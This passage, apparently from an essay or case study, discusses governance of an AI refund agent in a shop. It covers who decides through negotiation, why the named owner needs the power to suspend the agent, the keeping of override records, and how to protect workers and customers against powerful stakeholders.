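Negotiation can also blur responsibility, because everyone at the review can say that the group made the decision. Herrmann acknowledges that operators who adjust a system themselves may make informal decisions that managers cannot follow. The shop can reduce this risk by having the group advise and Maas decide, and by recording her decision and who disagreed. However, a named owner could become a moral crumple zone if she had to answer for an agent that finance would not let her stop. She needs the power to suspend it and enough staff to take over its work. If a refund goes wrong even though everyone followed the mandate, the shop should check whether the mandate was wrong before blaming staff.

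The most powerful people may get their way whatever the procedure. At the car maker, managers could restrict adjustments to key users over the operators' objections. Crane says Railway's customers had asked for more limited tokens for years without getting them. Customer service workers might keep quiet about an agent's mistakes or successes if they expect to lose their jobs once it improves. Bara admits that companies which reward speed over accuracy will evade his rules.

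Without negotiation, power would remain with whoever sets the defaults, and others would have fewer chances to notice or object. The shop can protect weaker participants by letting workers put items on the agenda, keeping override records out of their appraisals and giving the consumer adviser access to the refusals. Managers can withdraw these protections, unlike the legal rights of a German works council. If finance can overrule everyone else at the review, the record should name finance as the decision-maker, so that a customer who complains knows whose decision to challenge.
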